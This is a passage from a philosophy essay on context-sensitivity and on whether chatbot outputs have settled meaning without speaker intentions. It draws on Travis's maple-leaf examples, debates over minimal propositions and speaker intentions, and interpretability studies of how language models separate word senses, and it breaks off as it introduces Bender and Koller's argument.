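The first premise rests on people's judgements, and readers of Travis usually learn his verdict along with the story. Hansen shows why this is a worry using an older example from J. L. Austin, in which a man in a hurry drives over a child's go-cart. Austin had little doubt that the man did this intentionally but not deliberately. When Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave people the story with the two words swapped in the verdict, their reactions reversed, and people who saw no verdict didn't agree with Austin.

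Hansen and Chemla therefore tested Travis's examples without his verdicts and in random order. In their version of the maple story, one friend wants green leaves for a stage set and another wants them for a chemistry study. Some participants read that Pia said her leaves were green, and others that she said they weren't. People tended to judge as Travis does, even on the first example of its kind they saw, so the effect doesn't depend on comparing the two occasions. The effect of context on sentences about what someone "knows" was weaker, and it disappeared on first viewing. Hansen says this doesn't prove the judgements are reasonable, but it is good evidence that Travis didn't produce them by telling his readers what to think.

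### Hidden slots

Indexicalists explain the difference between Pia's two remarks by adding unpronounced elements to the grammar. "Green" might come with a variable for the respect in which something is green. The photographer's conversation would set this variable to the leaf's surface, and the botanist's would set it to the leaf's natural colour. Context would then contribute only through saturation, as it does with "that".

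They have an argument for such variables from sentences about the weather. If George, on the phone, answers a question about London with "It's raining", he says that it is raining in London. Contextualists treat the place as a product of modulation. Indexicalists, among them Jason Stanley and Szabó, give the sentence this underlying form:

It is raining (t, l)

In "It's raining", the present tense supplies the time t, and context supplies the location l. Contextualists note that "Whenever Bob lights a cigarette, it rains" can mean that it rains wherever Bob lights one. The place changes from cigarette to cigarette, so they conclude that this sentence must contain a variable for the place, and that "It's raining" must contain the same variable.

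Recanati considers this argument fallacious, and its last step is open to doubt. The words "whenever Bob lights a cigarette" might themselves introduce the variable, in which case the longer sentence would be no evidence about the shorter one. Cappelen and Lepore object that the same reasoning would introduce far too many variables.

Colour words are a problem for indexicalists because they seem to require many variables. In another example, Travis asks whether "This kettle is black" would be true of an aluminium kettle covered in soot, a painted one, or a cast-iron one glowing from heat. A variable for the respect in which the kettle must be black might deal with the paint, but the glowing kettle seems to need another for lighting or temperature, and a chipped kettle another for how much of the surface must be black. An indexicalist could combine these into one very flexible variable, but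 it would then be little more than a label for whatever context contributes.

Contextualists need to explain why context can't add just anything. Stanley points out that "Every Frenchman is seated" can be about every Frenchman in the classroom, but never about every Frenchman or Dutchman in the classroom. Indexicalists would explain this by saying that the sentence has a slot for the place but none for Dutchmen. They add that if nothing in the language governs what context adds, it is hard to say when a speaker has used a sentence wrongly.

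The difference between the two sides matters less, however, for someone reading a chatbot's output. Both think that "The leaves are green" doesn't express one proposition until the context settles what sort of greenness is at issue. If the sentence has a slot for the sort of greenness but nothing fills it, the proposition is as open as it would be without the slot.

### Does a thin proposition survive?

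Cappelen and Lepore can reply by appealing to speech act pluralism. Both times, Pia's sentence expresses the proposition that the leaves are green. People are judging the truth of other things she asserts, perhaps that the leaves look green enough to photograph, or that they are suitable for the botanist's study. The experiments can't refute this, since participants judged Pia's remarks, and a minimalist agrees that the remarks differ.

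Cappelen and Lepore, in *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, also try to show that the examples leave ordinary truth conditions intact. Smith has been dieting and weighs 80 kg in the morning, undressed and before breakfast. That afternoon a colleague says "Smith weighs 80 kg", which seems true even though Smith has just had a huge lunch and is wearing a heavy overcoat. But the same words seem false if someone says them at that moment beside the lift Smith is about to enter, which can take only another 80 kg. Cappelen and Lepore observe that anyone who considers the remark at the lift false will also deny that Smith weighs 80 kg. In both cases the remark's truth value matches whether Smith weighs 80 kg, so "Smith weighs 80 kg" is still true if and only if Smith weighs 80 kg.

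This isn't convincing, because there is only one Smith and the two remarks are simultaneous. A reader who accepts both judgements has to say, when thinking about the diet, that Smith weighs 80 kg and, when thinking about the lift, that he doesn't. As contextualists would expect, the biconditional holds in each case because a change of standard affects both halves equally.

Cappelen and Lepore have a better objection to Travis's own explanation. He says that Pia's first remark is true because the leaves counted as green on that occasion. But this seems to imply a general rule that "The leaves are green" is true in a context if and only if the leaves count as green in that context. Speakers apparently follow this rule routinely, so Cappelen and Lepore see no reason to deny that it belongs to the meaning of the words. This does show that meaning contributes something general to truth conditions.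 But Travis can accept that with little loss, because the rule doesn't specify what counts as green for a botanist, and a reader who has only the sentence still can't work out which proposition it expresses.

### Can a contextualist stop halfway?

Leslie reports in *Moderately Sensitive Semantics* that most semanticists consider themselves moderate contextualists in another sense of the phrase. They think the context-sensitive part of a language is broad but limited, so it might include "ready" but not "went". Cappelen and Lepore argue that this position is unstable.

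They keep asking questions, as they did about John's trip to the gym. A moderate contextualist completes "Steel isn't strong enough" as "Steel isn't strong enough to support the roof", but the longer sentence doesn't specify how long the steel must hold the roof up, or at what temperature. If one unanswered question makes a sentence incomplete, the longer sentence is incomplete too.

The argument works against moderates who rely on unanswered questions alone, but Bach can repeat that not every question needs an answer. Indexicalist moderates can also appeal to grammatical evidence, such as the sentence about Bob's cigarettes. They are more vulnerable to examples like the squash ball and the maple, because "round" and "green" don't seem incomplete, but judgements about them still shift with the occasion.

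Cappelen and Lepore then argue that unanswered questions are not an objection to any view. Contextualists believe that utterances, at least, have truth conditions. If no statement of those conditions could answer every question of the form "Would it be true if ...?", then leaving some unanswered is compatible with having truth conditions. If a full statement is possible, contextualists should explain what it would look like, and whether it would have to describe the whole universe. This is a strong reply to the incompleteness argument, but it doesn't affect the argument about Pia's leaves, which starts from a difference in truth value.

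MacFarlane notes that the strategy is risky. Cappelen and Lepore accept everything the radicals say against the moderates, so if minimal propositions turn out not to exist, they will have to become radicals themselves.

### What minimal propositions are for

Contextualists often say that minimal propositions serve no purpose, since speakers rarely mean them. Mary, looking into the refrigerator, didn't mean that no beers exist. Cappelen and Lepore think hearers still use such propositions. According to MacFarlane, they suggest that an audience may notice that the proposition a sentence expresses is too trivial to be worth saying, and infer that the speaker must mean something more specific.

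For this to work, speakers and hearers must have some grasp of the minimal proposition, and MacFarlane doubts that they do. He asks what the world would have to be like for his seven-year-old niece Chiara to be just plain tall. She is tall for her age, which is one way of being tall. But being tall compared with an ant is another, so it seems that anything with any height is tall. By the same reasoning, nearly everything is short. MacFarlane agrees with Cappelen and Lepore that semanticists needn't answer such questions, but he objects that their theory requires the questions to have answers, while ordinary speakers treat them as misguided.

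He illustrates this with a conversation about ants. Someone watching ants on a pavement says of the largest, "That's a big one", and later, as it disappears into a crack, "Boy, that ant is small". A minimalist asks whether the ant is big or small, and won't accept the reply that it is big for an ant and small compared with most things. If there were a property of being just plain big, "I don't know" would at least be a sensible answer, but even that seems out of place. If minimalists say that ordinary people are confused about words like "big", they will have trouble appealing to ordinary people's reports of what others said, which are some of their main evidence.

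Philosophers usually evaluate a proposition at a possible world, but MacFarlane suggests evaluating it at a pair ⟨w, c⟩, where w is a world and c is a "counts-as" parameter that fixes what things must be like to count as having each property. "The leaves are green" can then express a single proposition, which is true at ⟨w, c₁⟩, where green paint is enough, and false at ⟨w, c₂⟩, where it isn't. Pia says the same thing to the photographer and the botanist, but the first conversation selects c₁ and the second c₂. This lets MacFarlane reject the third premise of the argument. In the ant conversation, the questioner has brought up two incompatible settings of c, so the context no longer selects one and the question has no answer.

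The proposal preserves the minimalist's claim that the sentence expresses the same proposition in every conversation, but it does so by letting context determine whether each remark is true. MacFarlane says it could equally well be considered a version of radical contextualism.

Some of what minimalists use minimal propositions to explain can be explained without propositions. Bach argues that his propositional radicals are constant enough to help strangers understand each other, because a speaker nearly always means more than the sentence expresses anyway. Borg's point about liability for "This contains no nuts" is harder to dismiss, but Travis could explain it too. People with allergies rely on such a statement, so it has to be good enough for that purpose, whatever the seller had in mind.

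Cappelen and Lepore have also argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) suggests that an artificial system built on contextualist principles and able to converse would be evidence against their argument, though he finds that the networks behind current chatbots do not fit either view neatly. The contextualists seem to have the stronger case in this dispute. Something must stay constant when people use the same sentence in different conversations, but minimalists have not shown that it must be something true or false.

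### What indeterminacy would cost

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a maple and asks a chatbot to describe it, without saying why. The output includes the sentence "The leaves are green". If contextualists are right, and the conversation doesn't settle what the description is for, the sentence has several candidate propositions, including that the leaves are green on the surface, that their natural colour is green, and that they are green both inside and on the surface. The table shows whether the sentence is true on each of these readings for leaves in different conditions.

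| Actual condition of the leaves | Green on the surface | Naturally green | Green right through | "The leaves are green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, unpainted | True | True | True | True on all |
| Russet, unpainted | False | False | False | False on all |
| Russet, painted green | True | False | False | True on some |
| Green, painted red | False | True | False | True on some |

Nothing has selected one candidate proposition, but this doesn't affect the output's truth value when the leaves are unpainted. If they are russet and unpainted, the output is false, just as "A bat is stuck in the window" is false when there is no bat of either kind. Philosophers who work on vagueness similarly call a sentence "supertrue" if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise.

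The painted leaves are the difficult case, because the output is neither simply right nor simply wrong about them, and two users could draw opposite conclusions from it with equal justification. A photographer might be satisfied with the leaves, while a botanist would have a wasted journey. One can still say exactly what is right about the output (the surface is green) and what isn't. Some longer sentences also keep a settled truth value when their parts don't. "Either the leaves are green or they aren't" is true on all three candidates, provided that "green" is read the same way both times.

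The conversation may also rule out some candidates. If the user had mentioned that she needed leaves for a study of green-leaf chemistry, that would rule out the surface reading, and the sentence would be false of Pia's painted tree on both remaining readings.

Travis would have reservations about the table, because he rejects the idea that a sentence comes with a fixed stock of understandings from which context picks one. He thinks understanding a statement partly consists in a sensitivity to circumstances that no list can capture. So there may be no complete set of candidates to check, and one can invent an odd purpose for which even an ordinary summer leaf wouldn't count as green. The method has to be limited to understandings that would be reasonable in the conversation, and people may disagree about which those are. But anyone who can tell that Pia misled the botanist is already making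 judgements of this kind.

Indeterminacy matters more for some outputs than for others. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true whether "capital" means the city that the constitution names or the city where the government sits. "Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands" is true on the first reading and false on the second, because the Dutch government sits in The Hague.

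## Whether a speaker's intentions are needed to settle what an output says

Minimalists need something to settle which words are being used before they can work out what a sentence says, and contextualists need something to settle what counts as green or round on a given occasion. Many philosophers of language think that a human speaker's intention settles both. If they are right and chatbots have no intentions, it is hard to see what could settle either for chatbot outputs.

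Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
- An utterance is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, which are intentions to affect an audience partly by getting it to recognise those very intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language model outputs are meaningful. Stone and Stojnić argue that meaning doesn't require communicative intentions, even when the speaker is a person. Cappelen and Dever hold, as part of their whole hog thesis, that chatbots have such intentions.

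### What Sita meant by "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best case for intentions is an example in which a speaker's intention and her surroundings favour different readings. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a sports bat, as everyone else can see, so her listeners naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, "bat" stood for the animal because that is what she had in mind.

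In a variation, Sita knows that the thing is one kind of bat or the other but can't tell which. It would then be very odd for her to say flatly "A bat is stuck in the window", and one would expect this oddness if a speaker has to intend one of the two. They allow an exception for hearsay. If Sita overhears the remark and later reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", her report takes its content from the original speaker's intention, and she may not know what she has reported.

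The speaker also has to settle what pronouns refer to. On reading "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. But a reader who knows that Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away will picture Sita in them. With a little more background, readers could picture Maya in Sita's glasses, or Sita in Maya's. The grammar therefore allows four propositions, even if both pronouns refer to the two women just named. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can determine which one is expressed. They conclude that if a model without intentions outputs the two sentences, there is no fact about what it has said.

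They treat "Malik is quite tall" in the same way. Sita, his babysitter, is right when she says it because she is comparing his 130 centimetres with the average for five-year-old boys, which they put at 102 to 109. A model has no such comparison in mind, so its output is indeterminate unless it is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. This exception matters a good deal for chatbots, which mostly reply to prompts.

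### From ambiguous words to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even a sentence without ambiguous or context-sensitive words needs an intention to settle what it says. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and since there are infinitely many possible languages, there are infinitely many ways to interpret any string. A community's conventions pick out one interpretation, but these are arbitrary and vary from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about a car. So something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it is her intention.

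They don't think a speaker can make a word mean whatever she likes. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita can't use the sentence to say there is something in the back of the car, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her that way.

The last step is open to challenge. Someone who grew up in Leeds and has never heard of Canadian usage speaks British English because of her upbringing, and it seems unnecessary to add that she intends to. Small children also use words well without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate this sort of worry and reply that the attitudes they require are implicit. An implicit belief about what a word means is information stored in how a person's concepts are linked to the words she knows. Sita has one concept of flying mammals and another of sports equipment, and both are linked to "bat". An implicit intention is a connection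 from an internal representation to behaviour. If a belief containing the mammal concept leads Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she implicitly intends to speak of a mammal, even if she never thinks about meaning.

This requirement is much weaker than the nested intentions that Grice described, and it avoids some familiar objections to him. Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates perfectly well, although she hardly intends her carer to recognise her intention. A thought about the cookie presumably explains what she says, and that is enough for an implicit intention. Leighton also imagines someone who absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on paper, which a passer-by then treats as information about the weather. Here too, an idle thought about rain could have caused the words.

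If an implicit intention is a matter of which internal states cause which words, though, then whether language models meet this lighter requirement is at least partly an empirical question.

### Why models would lack implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models fall short even of this.

They argue first that tokenisation loses information about which strings are units of meaning, because tokens need not be meaningful parts of words. The word "bat" also enters the network with the same code whether it refers to the animal or to a cricket bat. Nothing in the vectors indicates that they stand for language, either. The same type of network, the transformer, can be trained on images, brain scans or protein sequences, and it processes numbers in every case.

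Their next reason is that training rewards only the prediction of tokens. They argue that any implicit beliefs a model might have are about the statistics of tokens, and that any implicit intention it might have is to predict the next token.

They also compare how a model and a person, Sita, would answer someone asking how to get from Jackson Heights in Queens to New York University. Sita understands the two names, remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops at West 4th Street, near the university, and says so because she wants to help. A model, they say, has no memories of Jackson Heights, only stored information about which tokens tend to occur together. When a program samples the next token at random, the alternatives can lead to answers that contradict each other, whereas the wordings Sita might choose between all express what she believes.

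The fixed code for "bat" is the weakest of these points, because the spoken word also sounds the same to human listeners whichever bat is meant. Stone and Stojnić note that a listener has to work out whether they heard "I want a racket" or, from somebody setting up a game of pool, "I want to rack it". The shared code is a problem only if later processing fails to tell the words apart. The argument from training also comes close to the redescription fallacy, since it infers what a model does from its training objective.

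Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments that are hard to reconcile with the view that language models store only statistics about tokens. The researchers looked for the internal pattern that makes Anthropic's model Claude more likely to produce a given word later. They gave the model four prompts asking for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, then replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Another prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model normally answers 8, but it answered 6 when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer.

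A single internal pattern therefore contributes to answers to several questions and helps cause the words in them. This is much of what Sita's concepts do in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intention. They could reply that the pattern is about the word "France" rather than the country, and swapping patterns can't rule this out.

Much fluent text also doesn't depend on patterns of this kind. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked only to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. So if these patterns are the nearest thing a model has to implicit intentions, it produces many words without any. The method also can't separate the two meanings of "bat". *Verbalizable Representations Form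 a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full account of the research, explains that the method assigns one pattern to each token in the vocabulary, so both meanings would share a pattern.

### Pretended meanings

Anyone who holds that outputs are meaningless must explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like writing. If the trail looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader, Sita, will automatically read it as English and may think of a flying mammal. In effect she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it, though she will readily agree that an ant's trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she supplies "ersatz meaning" and think users supply it for chatbot outputs too.

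Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the reply is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". She takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false, and she learns something true as a result. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, she has chosen the interpretation she is likely to learn the most from, rather than discovered what the output means.

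This view explains quite well why chatbots are useful. Stone and Stojnić object that it forces critics to call an output a text that readers tend to interpret as something false, instead of just calling it false. They also fear that it would make all meaning, including the meaning of what people say, depend on the interpreter. The roundabout wording seems a minor drawback, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer the second objection because they think people have implicit intentions and chatbots don't.

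Their remark about piggy-backing raises a more serious difficulty. If "tall" can take its comparison class from the user's prompt, it is unclear why "bat" can't take its sense from a prompt about mammals. They might allow this only when the user has already used the word. But then "Yes, bats can fly" would have a definite subject in reply to "Can these bats fly?", asked in front of a cave, but not in reply to "Which mammals can fly?", which is hard to believe.

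### Words without intentions

Stone and Stojnić start from how people produce speech. In psycholinguists' models, a speaker first forms a message, and a concept in it activates a word in her mental lexicon, the store of words she knows. The concept of a dog activates "dog", but some activation spreads to "bark", "cat" and "bone". The most active word then triggers the stages that handle grammar and sound.

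Speakers don't consciously control these stages, which sometimes go wrong. Someone may say "cat" for "dog", or "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". An error at a later stage turns "big feet" into "fig beet". The person who says "tennis bat" has produced "bat" although she intended to produce "racket", so intending to produce a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing it.

Stone and Stojnić conclude that which word a speaker produces depends on which item the process selected. Two people produce the same word if their selected items trace back, through a chain of people who learned the word from one another, to the same original coining. The word has its standing meaning even in a slip, such as "rats" for "cats".

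They extend the point to new names. If a friend draws a rooster and a frog and announces that "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round, then on their view Ted is still the rooster.

A chatbot doesn't need beliefs or aims to meet these conditions. During training, it has to acquire items connected to people's earlier uses of words, and when it produces text, the selection of one of these items has to shape the output.

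### Which cases tell the accounts apart

Sita's mistake about the cricket bat fits both accounts. Stone and Stojnić can say that her concept of a flying mammal activated the word for the mammal, so what she said was false. Because her intention and the selected word agree, the example can't show which of them determines the content.

Suppose a thought about cats leads a speaker to say, by a slip of the tongue, "Rats belong to the family Felidae". By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, she should have an implicit intention to speak of cats, yet what she said was about rats. They could insist that she literally said nothing, but a quiz master would mark her answer wrong rather than blank. Or they could say that the activated item for "rats", with its link to her concept of rats, is itself an implicit attitude. This seems the better reply, but it brings their account of human speakers close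 to Stone and Stojnić's. Both accounts would then hold that the internal item that causes a word, and is linked to a meaning, settles which word it is.

The example of the doctor who points at the wrong room gives Stone and Stojnić less support. He had Mary and six o'clock in mind, but he presumably also intended to refer to the patient in the room he was pointing at, and to the time two hours after he spoke. Those intentions yield the nurse's interpretation, so someone who thinks intentions are needed to settle what is said can accept that interpretation.

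Another of Stone and Stojnić's cases supports their view better. The doctor accidentally sends the nurse a text he wrote for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse tests a patient at four. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to call the nurse's understanding an illusion of meaning. One could reply that the message was about a school test and that the nurse merely had good reason to think otherwise.

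The slips show that a speaker can lack the particular intention that matches her words, but all these speakers still have other intentions, such as to speak English and to tell somebody something. Stone and Stojnić need a further argument to show that words could have their meaning if their producer had no intentions at all, and for this they rely on their claim that models select words much as people do.

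### Whether models separate the two bats

That claim can be tested. Stone and Stojnić support it with 2019 and 2021 studies of BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence at once, whereas chatbots produce text from left to right. Models that work like chatbots now provide better evidence.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, examined three such models, of which the largest has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave each model pairs of sentences that use the same spelling in different senses, and recorded the vector for the ambiguous word at every layer, which is one stage of the network's processing. They then measured how far apart the two vectors, a and b, pointed:

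distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In a second experiment, the researchers moved the vector from one sentence into the other and let the model finish its computation. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. The table gives the results for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank". Distances are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

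| Model | Distance in early layers | Distance in middle layers | Distance in late layers | Match after early swap | Match after middle swap | Match after late swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

In all three models the vectors move apart in the middle layers and partly come back together later, while the predictions continue to diverge. Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction is still present in the late layers, in a form that distance doesn't measure well.

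The swaps in the middle layers are more informative than the late ones. Less computation remains after a later swap, so a very late swap would carry over the prediction however the vectors differed. The researchers also kept only pairs for which a model's predictions clearly differed, so some separation is unsurprising.

Word order is another problem. These models read from left to right, so in the test sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for "bank" can't contain anything about a river. In Llama, word order alone doesn't explain the distances. The median distance in its middle layers was 0.55 for the ambiguous words and 0.22 for words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". But the sentences with ambiguous words also differed in vocabulary, which may explain some of the distance.

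Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided this problem by putting the clue first. They compared sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how closely the two uses of "lamb" are related. The distance between the vectors accounted for 15% of the variation in people's ratings in a model with 14 million parameters and 60% in one with 6.9 billion, close to the human benchmark of 64%.

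They also found that certain attention heads, which are components of the attention mechanism, draw information from "marinated" when the model processes "lamb". When the researchers disabled these heads, the models became worse at distinguishing the two uses, and the smallest model declined most. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), which studied a different method for reading a network's internal states, also concluded that attention and the deeper layers help to distinguish a word's senses.

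Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) report contrary evidence in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a study of individual neurons in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared neuron activity for one word used in two senses with activity for two different words that share a sense. In all nine models, activity overlapped more when the spelling was shared than when the meaning was. Fewer than 1% of neurons responded very differently to a word's two senses.

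These few neurons do distinguish the senses, however. In GPT-2, a simple classifier that used only them identified the right sense 91% of the time, compared with 42% for neurons that respond alike to both senses. When the researchers disabled the neurons associated with one sense of a word, GPT-2 became noticeably worse at predicting text that used the word in that sense, while text with the other sense was largely unaffected. GPT-2 therefore does separate a word's senses, and the separation affects its output, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that "bat" goes in as a single code, and the spelling strongly affects later processing.

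All three teams examined models that had already read the ambiguous word, so their results show that a model separates the two words, but not quite that it selects one when it writes. When a chatbot produces "bat", the choice depends on its state just before the word, and a model's vocabulary typically has one token for both words. Stone and Stojnić's account requires that earlier state to favour one of them already. Anthropic found something of this general kind in Claude's rhyming couplets. The word that will end a line is present internally when the line begins, and swapping it for another changes the whole line. Nobody has yet shown this for two words with the same spelling.

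### Pronouns and the structure of discourse

For words like "she", Stone and Stojnić replace intentions with rules of discourse. On their account, a pronoun refers to the most prominent candidate that fits its grammatical features, and linguistic rules determine which candidate is most prominent at each point. Some of these rules depend on coherence relations, which are the ways successive sentences connect in meaning. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" makes sense because readers take the second sentence to explain the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", readers look for an explanation and can't find one.

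These relations can change what a pronoun refers to. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" may describe Liz's reaction to what Phil did, in which case "him" refers to Phil. It may instead describe two similar things done to Stanley, and then "him" refers to Stanley.

A defender of intentions can say that such relations are just clues to what the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić answer with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd, as though the speaker had got Reagan's gender wrong. If hearers were simply looking for the most plausible intention, they would immediately take "her" to mean Thatcher, since she is a woman, she has just been mentioned, and the sentence would make sense that way. Even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, the sentence still sounds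 like a mistake. So the parallel between the two clauses seems to impose a rule that the speaker's intention can't override.

This is good evidence against the idea that a pronoun refers to whatever the speaker has in mind, but weaker evidence that rules settle everything. Stone and Stojnić accept that stressing "her" makes the reference to Thatcher available, and plain text often doesn't show stress.

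The sentences about Sita and Maya show a larger gap. If the second sentence explains the first, "she" could still refer to either Sita, whose red glasses allowed her to see that far, or Maya, whose red glasses made her easy to spot. The relation between the sentences is the same on both readings, so a further rule would be needed to determine whom "she" refers to.

Even when a relation settles what a pronoun refers to, as with Phil and Stanley, something has to settle which relation applies. Stone and Stojnić treat that sentence as ambiguous between two underlying structures, each of which fixes what "him" refers to. The referent then depends on which structure the speaker or chatbot produced, and the process that produced the sentence presumably settles that, as with "bat". Scott and colleagues tested only ambiguous words, and they leave open whether their findings extend to ambiguities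 of structure and reference.

### Whether the rules cover "tall"

Stone and Stojnić believe that similar rules govern context-sensitive expressions in general, including the standards for vague words. They don't work out a rule for "tall", and they acknowledge that these proposals need further support before anyone can apply them to chatbots.

Rules do seem to govern some uses. "Anna is tall for a five-year-old, and so is Malik" can only mean that Malik is tall for a five-year-old. If Malik is forty, the sentence sounds like a mistake, and hearers don't reinterpret it as comparing him with other adults. This looks very similar to the Thatcher example.

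Other uses are more flexible. After "Malik is five", most people will understand "He is quite tall" as a comparison with other children of his age. But in "Malik is five and wants to ride the roller coaster, and luckily he is quite tall", readers know from their knowledge of roller coasters that the relevant standard is the height limit for the ride. For Stone and Stojnić, one mark of a linguistic rule is that it forces an interpretation on hearers even when another is more plausible. Here, hearers seem to adopt whatever standard is most plausible. Also, a conversation usually mentions only a few people whom "she" could refer to, but one can compare Malik with boys his age, his family, his class, or anyone else.

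So the discourse account is more convincing for "she" than for "tall". As with the painted leaves, this matters only when the possible readings differ in truth value. "Malik is quite tall" would be false by either standard if he were 90 centimetres tall. At 130 centimetres, the two standards give different results, so an output that doesn't indicate which one applies has no settled truth value.

### When an output opens a conversation

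Discourse rules have least to work with when nothing relevant has been said. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the opening line of a story and specifies nothing else, and the output is "A bat is stuck in the window". Once the program has produced "A", the model has to assign a probability to "bat" as the next token. In a simplified picture, that probability has two parts:

P("bat" | "A") = P("bat" for the animal | "A") + P("bat" for the equipment | "A")

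Suppose the animal contributes 0.003 to the probability of the token "bat" and the equipment contributes 0.001. The program samples the token using the total, 0.004, so choosing the token doesn't choose between the two words. The model would then be somewhat like Sita when she knows that there is a bat in the window but not which kind. The phrase "stuck in the window" doesn't settle which word is meant, because it fits both.

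If the next sentence is "It flapped its wings", readers will take "bat" to mean the animal. But on Stone and Stojnić's account, which word it is depends on the process that produced it, so the later sentence can only be evidence of which word it was. If the process never favoured one word over the other, there was no fact about which word it was, and the later sentence can't supply one. Stone and Stojnić could reply that a model selects its words over a longer stretch of text, but then they would need to say how long the stretch is and why.

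Researchers could investigate this by running the model many times from the same opening. If nearly all the continuations were about animals, that would suggest the model's state had settled on the animal sense by the end of the opening, whereas an even split would suggest it hadn't settled on either sense. Scott and colleagues' results don't show which outcome to expect, because they wrote each test sentence to make the sense of the ambiguous word clear.

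### Intentions from users and designers

The missing intention might also come from someone other than the chatbot, as it plainly could with older text-generating systems. The designers of a program that turns weather data into forecasts decide which words should express which data, so the intentions behind the forecasts are theirs. Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody designs a chatbot's sentences in this way. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" in its conversation with Guinzburg, no designer had decided that these words should refer to her essays.

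Designers do have more general intentions, for example that a chatbot should answer in British English. That intention could settle that "boot" may mean part of a car, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye thought an intention was needed to settle this sort of question. General intentions could also supply some standards of comparison. If a developer builds an app for children's doctors and instructs the model to describe height relative to age, we have good reason to read "Malik is quite tall" as a comparison with other five-year-olds. But no general instruction will settle whether "bat" in a particular sentence means the animal or the piece of sports equipment.

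Users have more specific intentions. Leighton notes that when someone asks a model to draft an email, communicative intentions are plainly present, but in the user rather than the model. If the user wants to tell her landlord about an animal, reads the draft "A bat is stuck in the window" and sends it, the email says what she means by it. A follower of Grice can accept this and regard the chatbot as her instrument.

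Someone who asks a question can't intend an answer she doesn't know, but she can settle how to understand the words in it. If she asks whether Malik is tall for his age, her question supplies the standard for the reply "Malik is quite tall", even if nobody intended the reply as a whole. Hattiangadi and Schoubye already allow Sita's report of an overheard remark to take its content from someone else's intention, and their comment about piggy-backing suggests something similar for chatbots. They would still object that Sita intends to pass on what she heard, while a model has no intention to use words as others use them. They reject the proposal that a model could get its meanings by deferring to a community of speakers for the same reason.

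Readers can supply an intention afterwards, but only for their own use of the words. The user who wanted the opening line of a story can decide that the bat is an animal, and if she keeps the line and continues with a description of its wings, that is what "bat" means in her story. Another user could open a story about a cricket club with the same sentence.

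## Whether training data settles what a model's words mean

If nobody's intention settles what a word in a model's output means, the model's training text might still do so. A chatbot's training text contains "Madrid", "plus" and "green" in an enormous number of sentences. Three arguments conclude that even this much text underdetermines meaning, that is, that it fits several incompatible interpretations equally well. They concern what names refer to, how a rule extends to cases nobody has considered, and what counts as green on a new occasion. A reply that works against one of these arguments may not work against another.

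### The octopus and the coconut catapult

The best-known argument that text can't fix reference comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They wrote it when BERT and GPT-2 were prominent models and some researchers were describing such systems as understanding language. By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

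M ⊆ E × I

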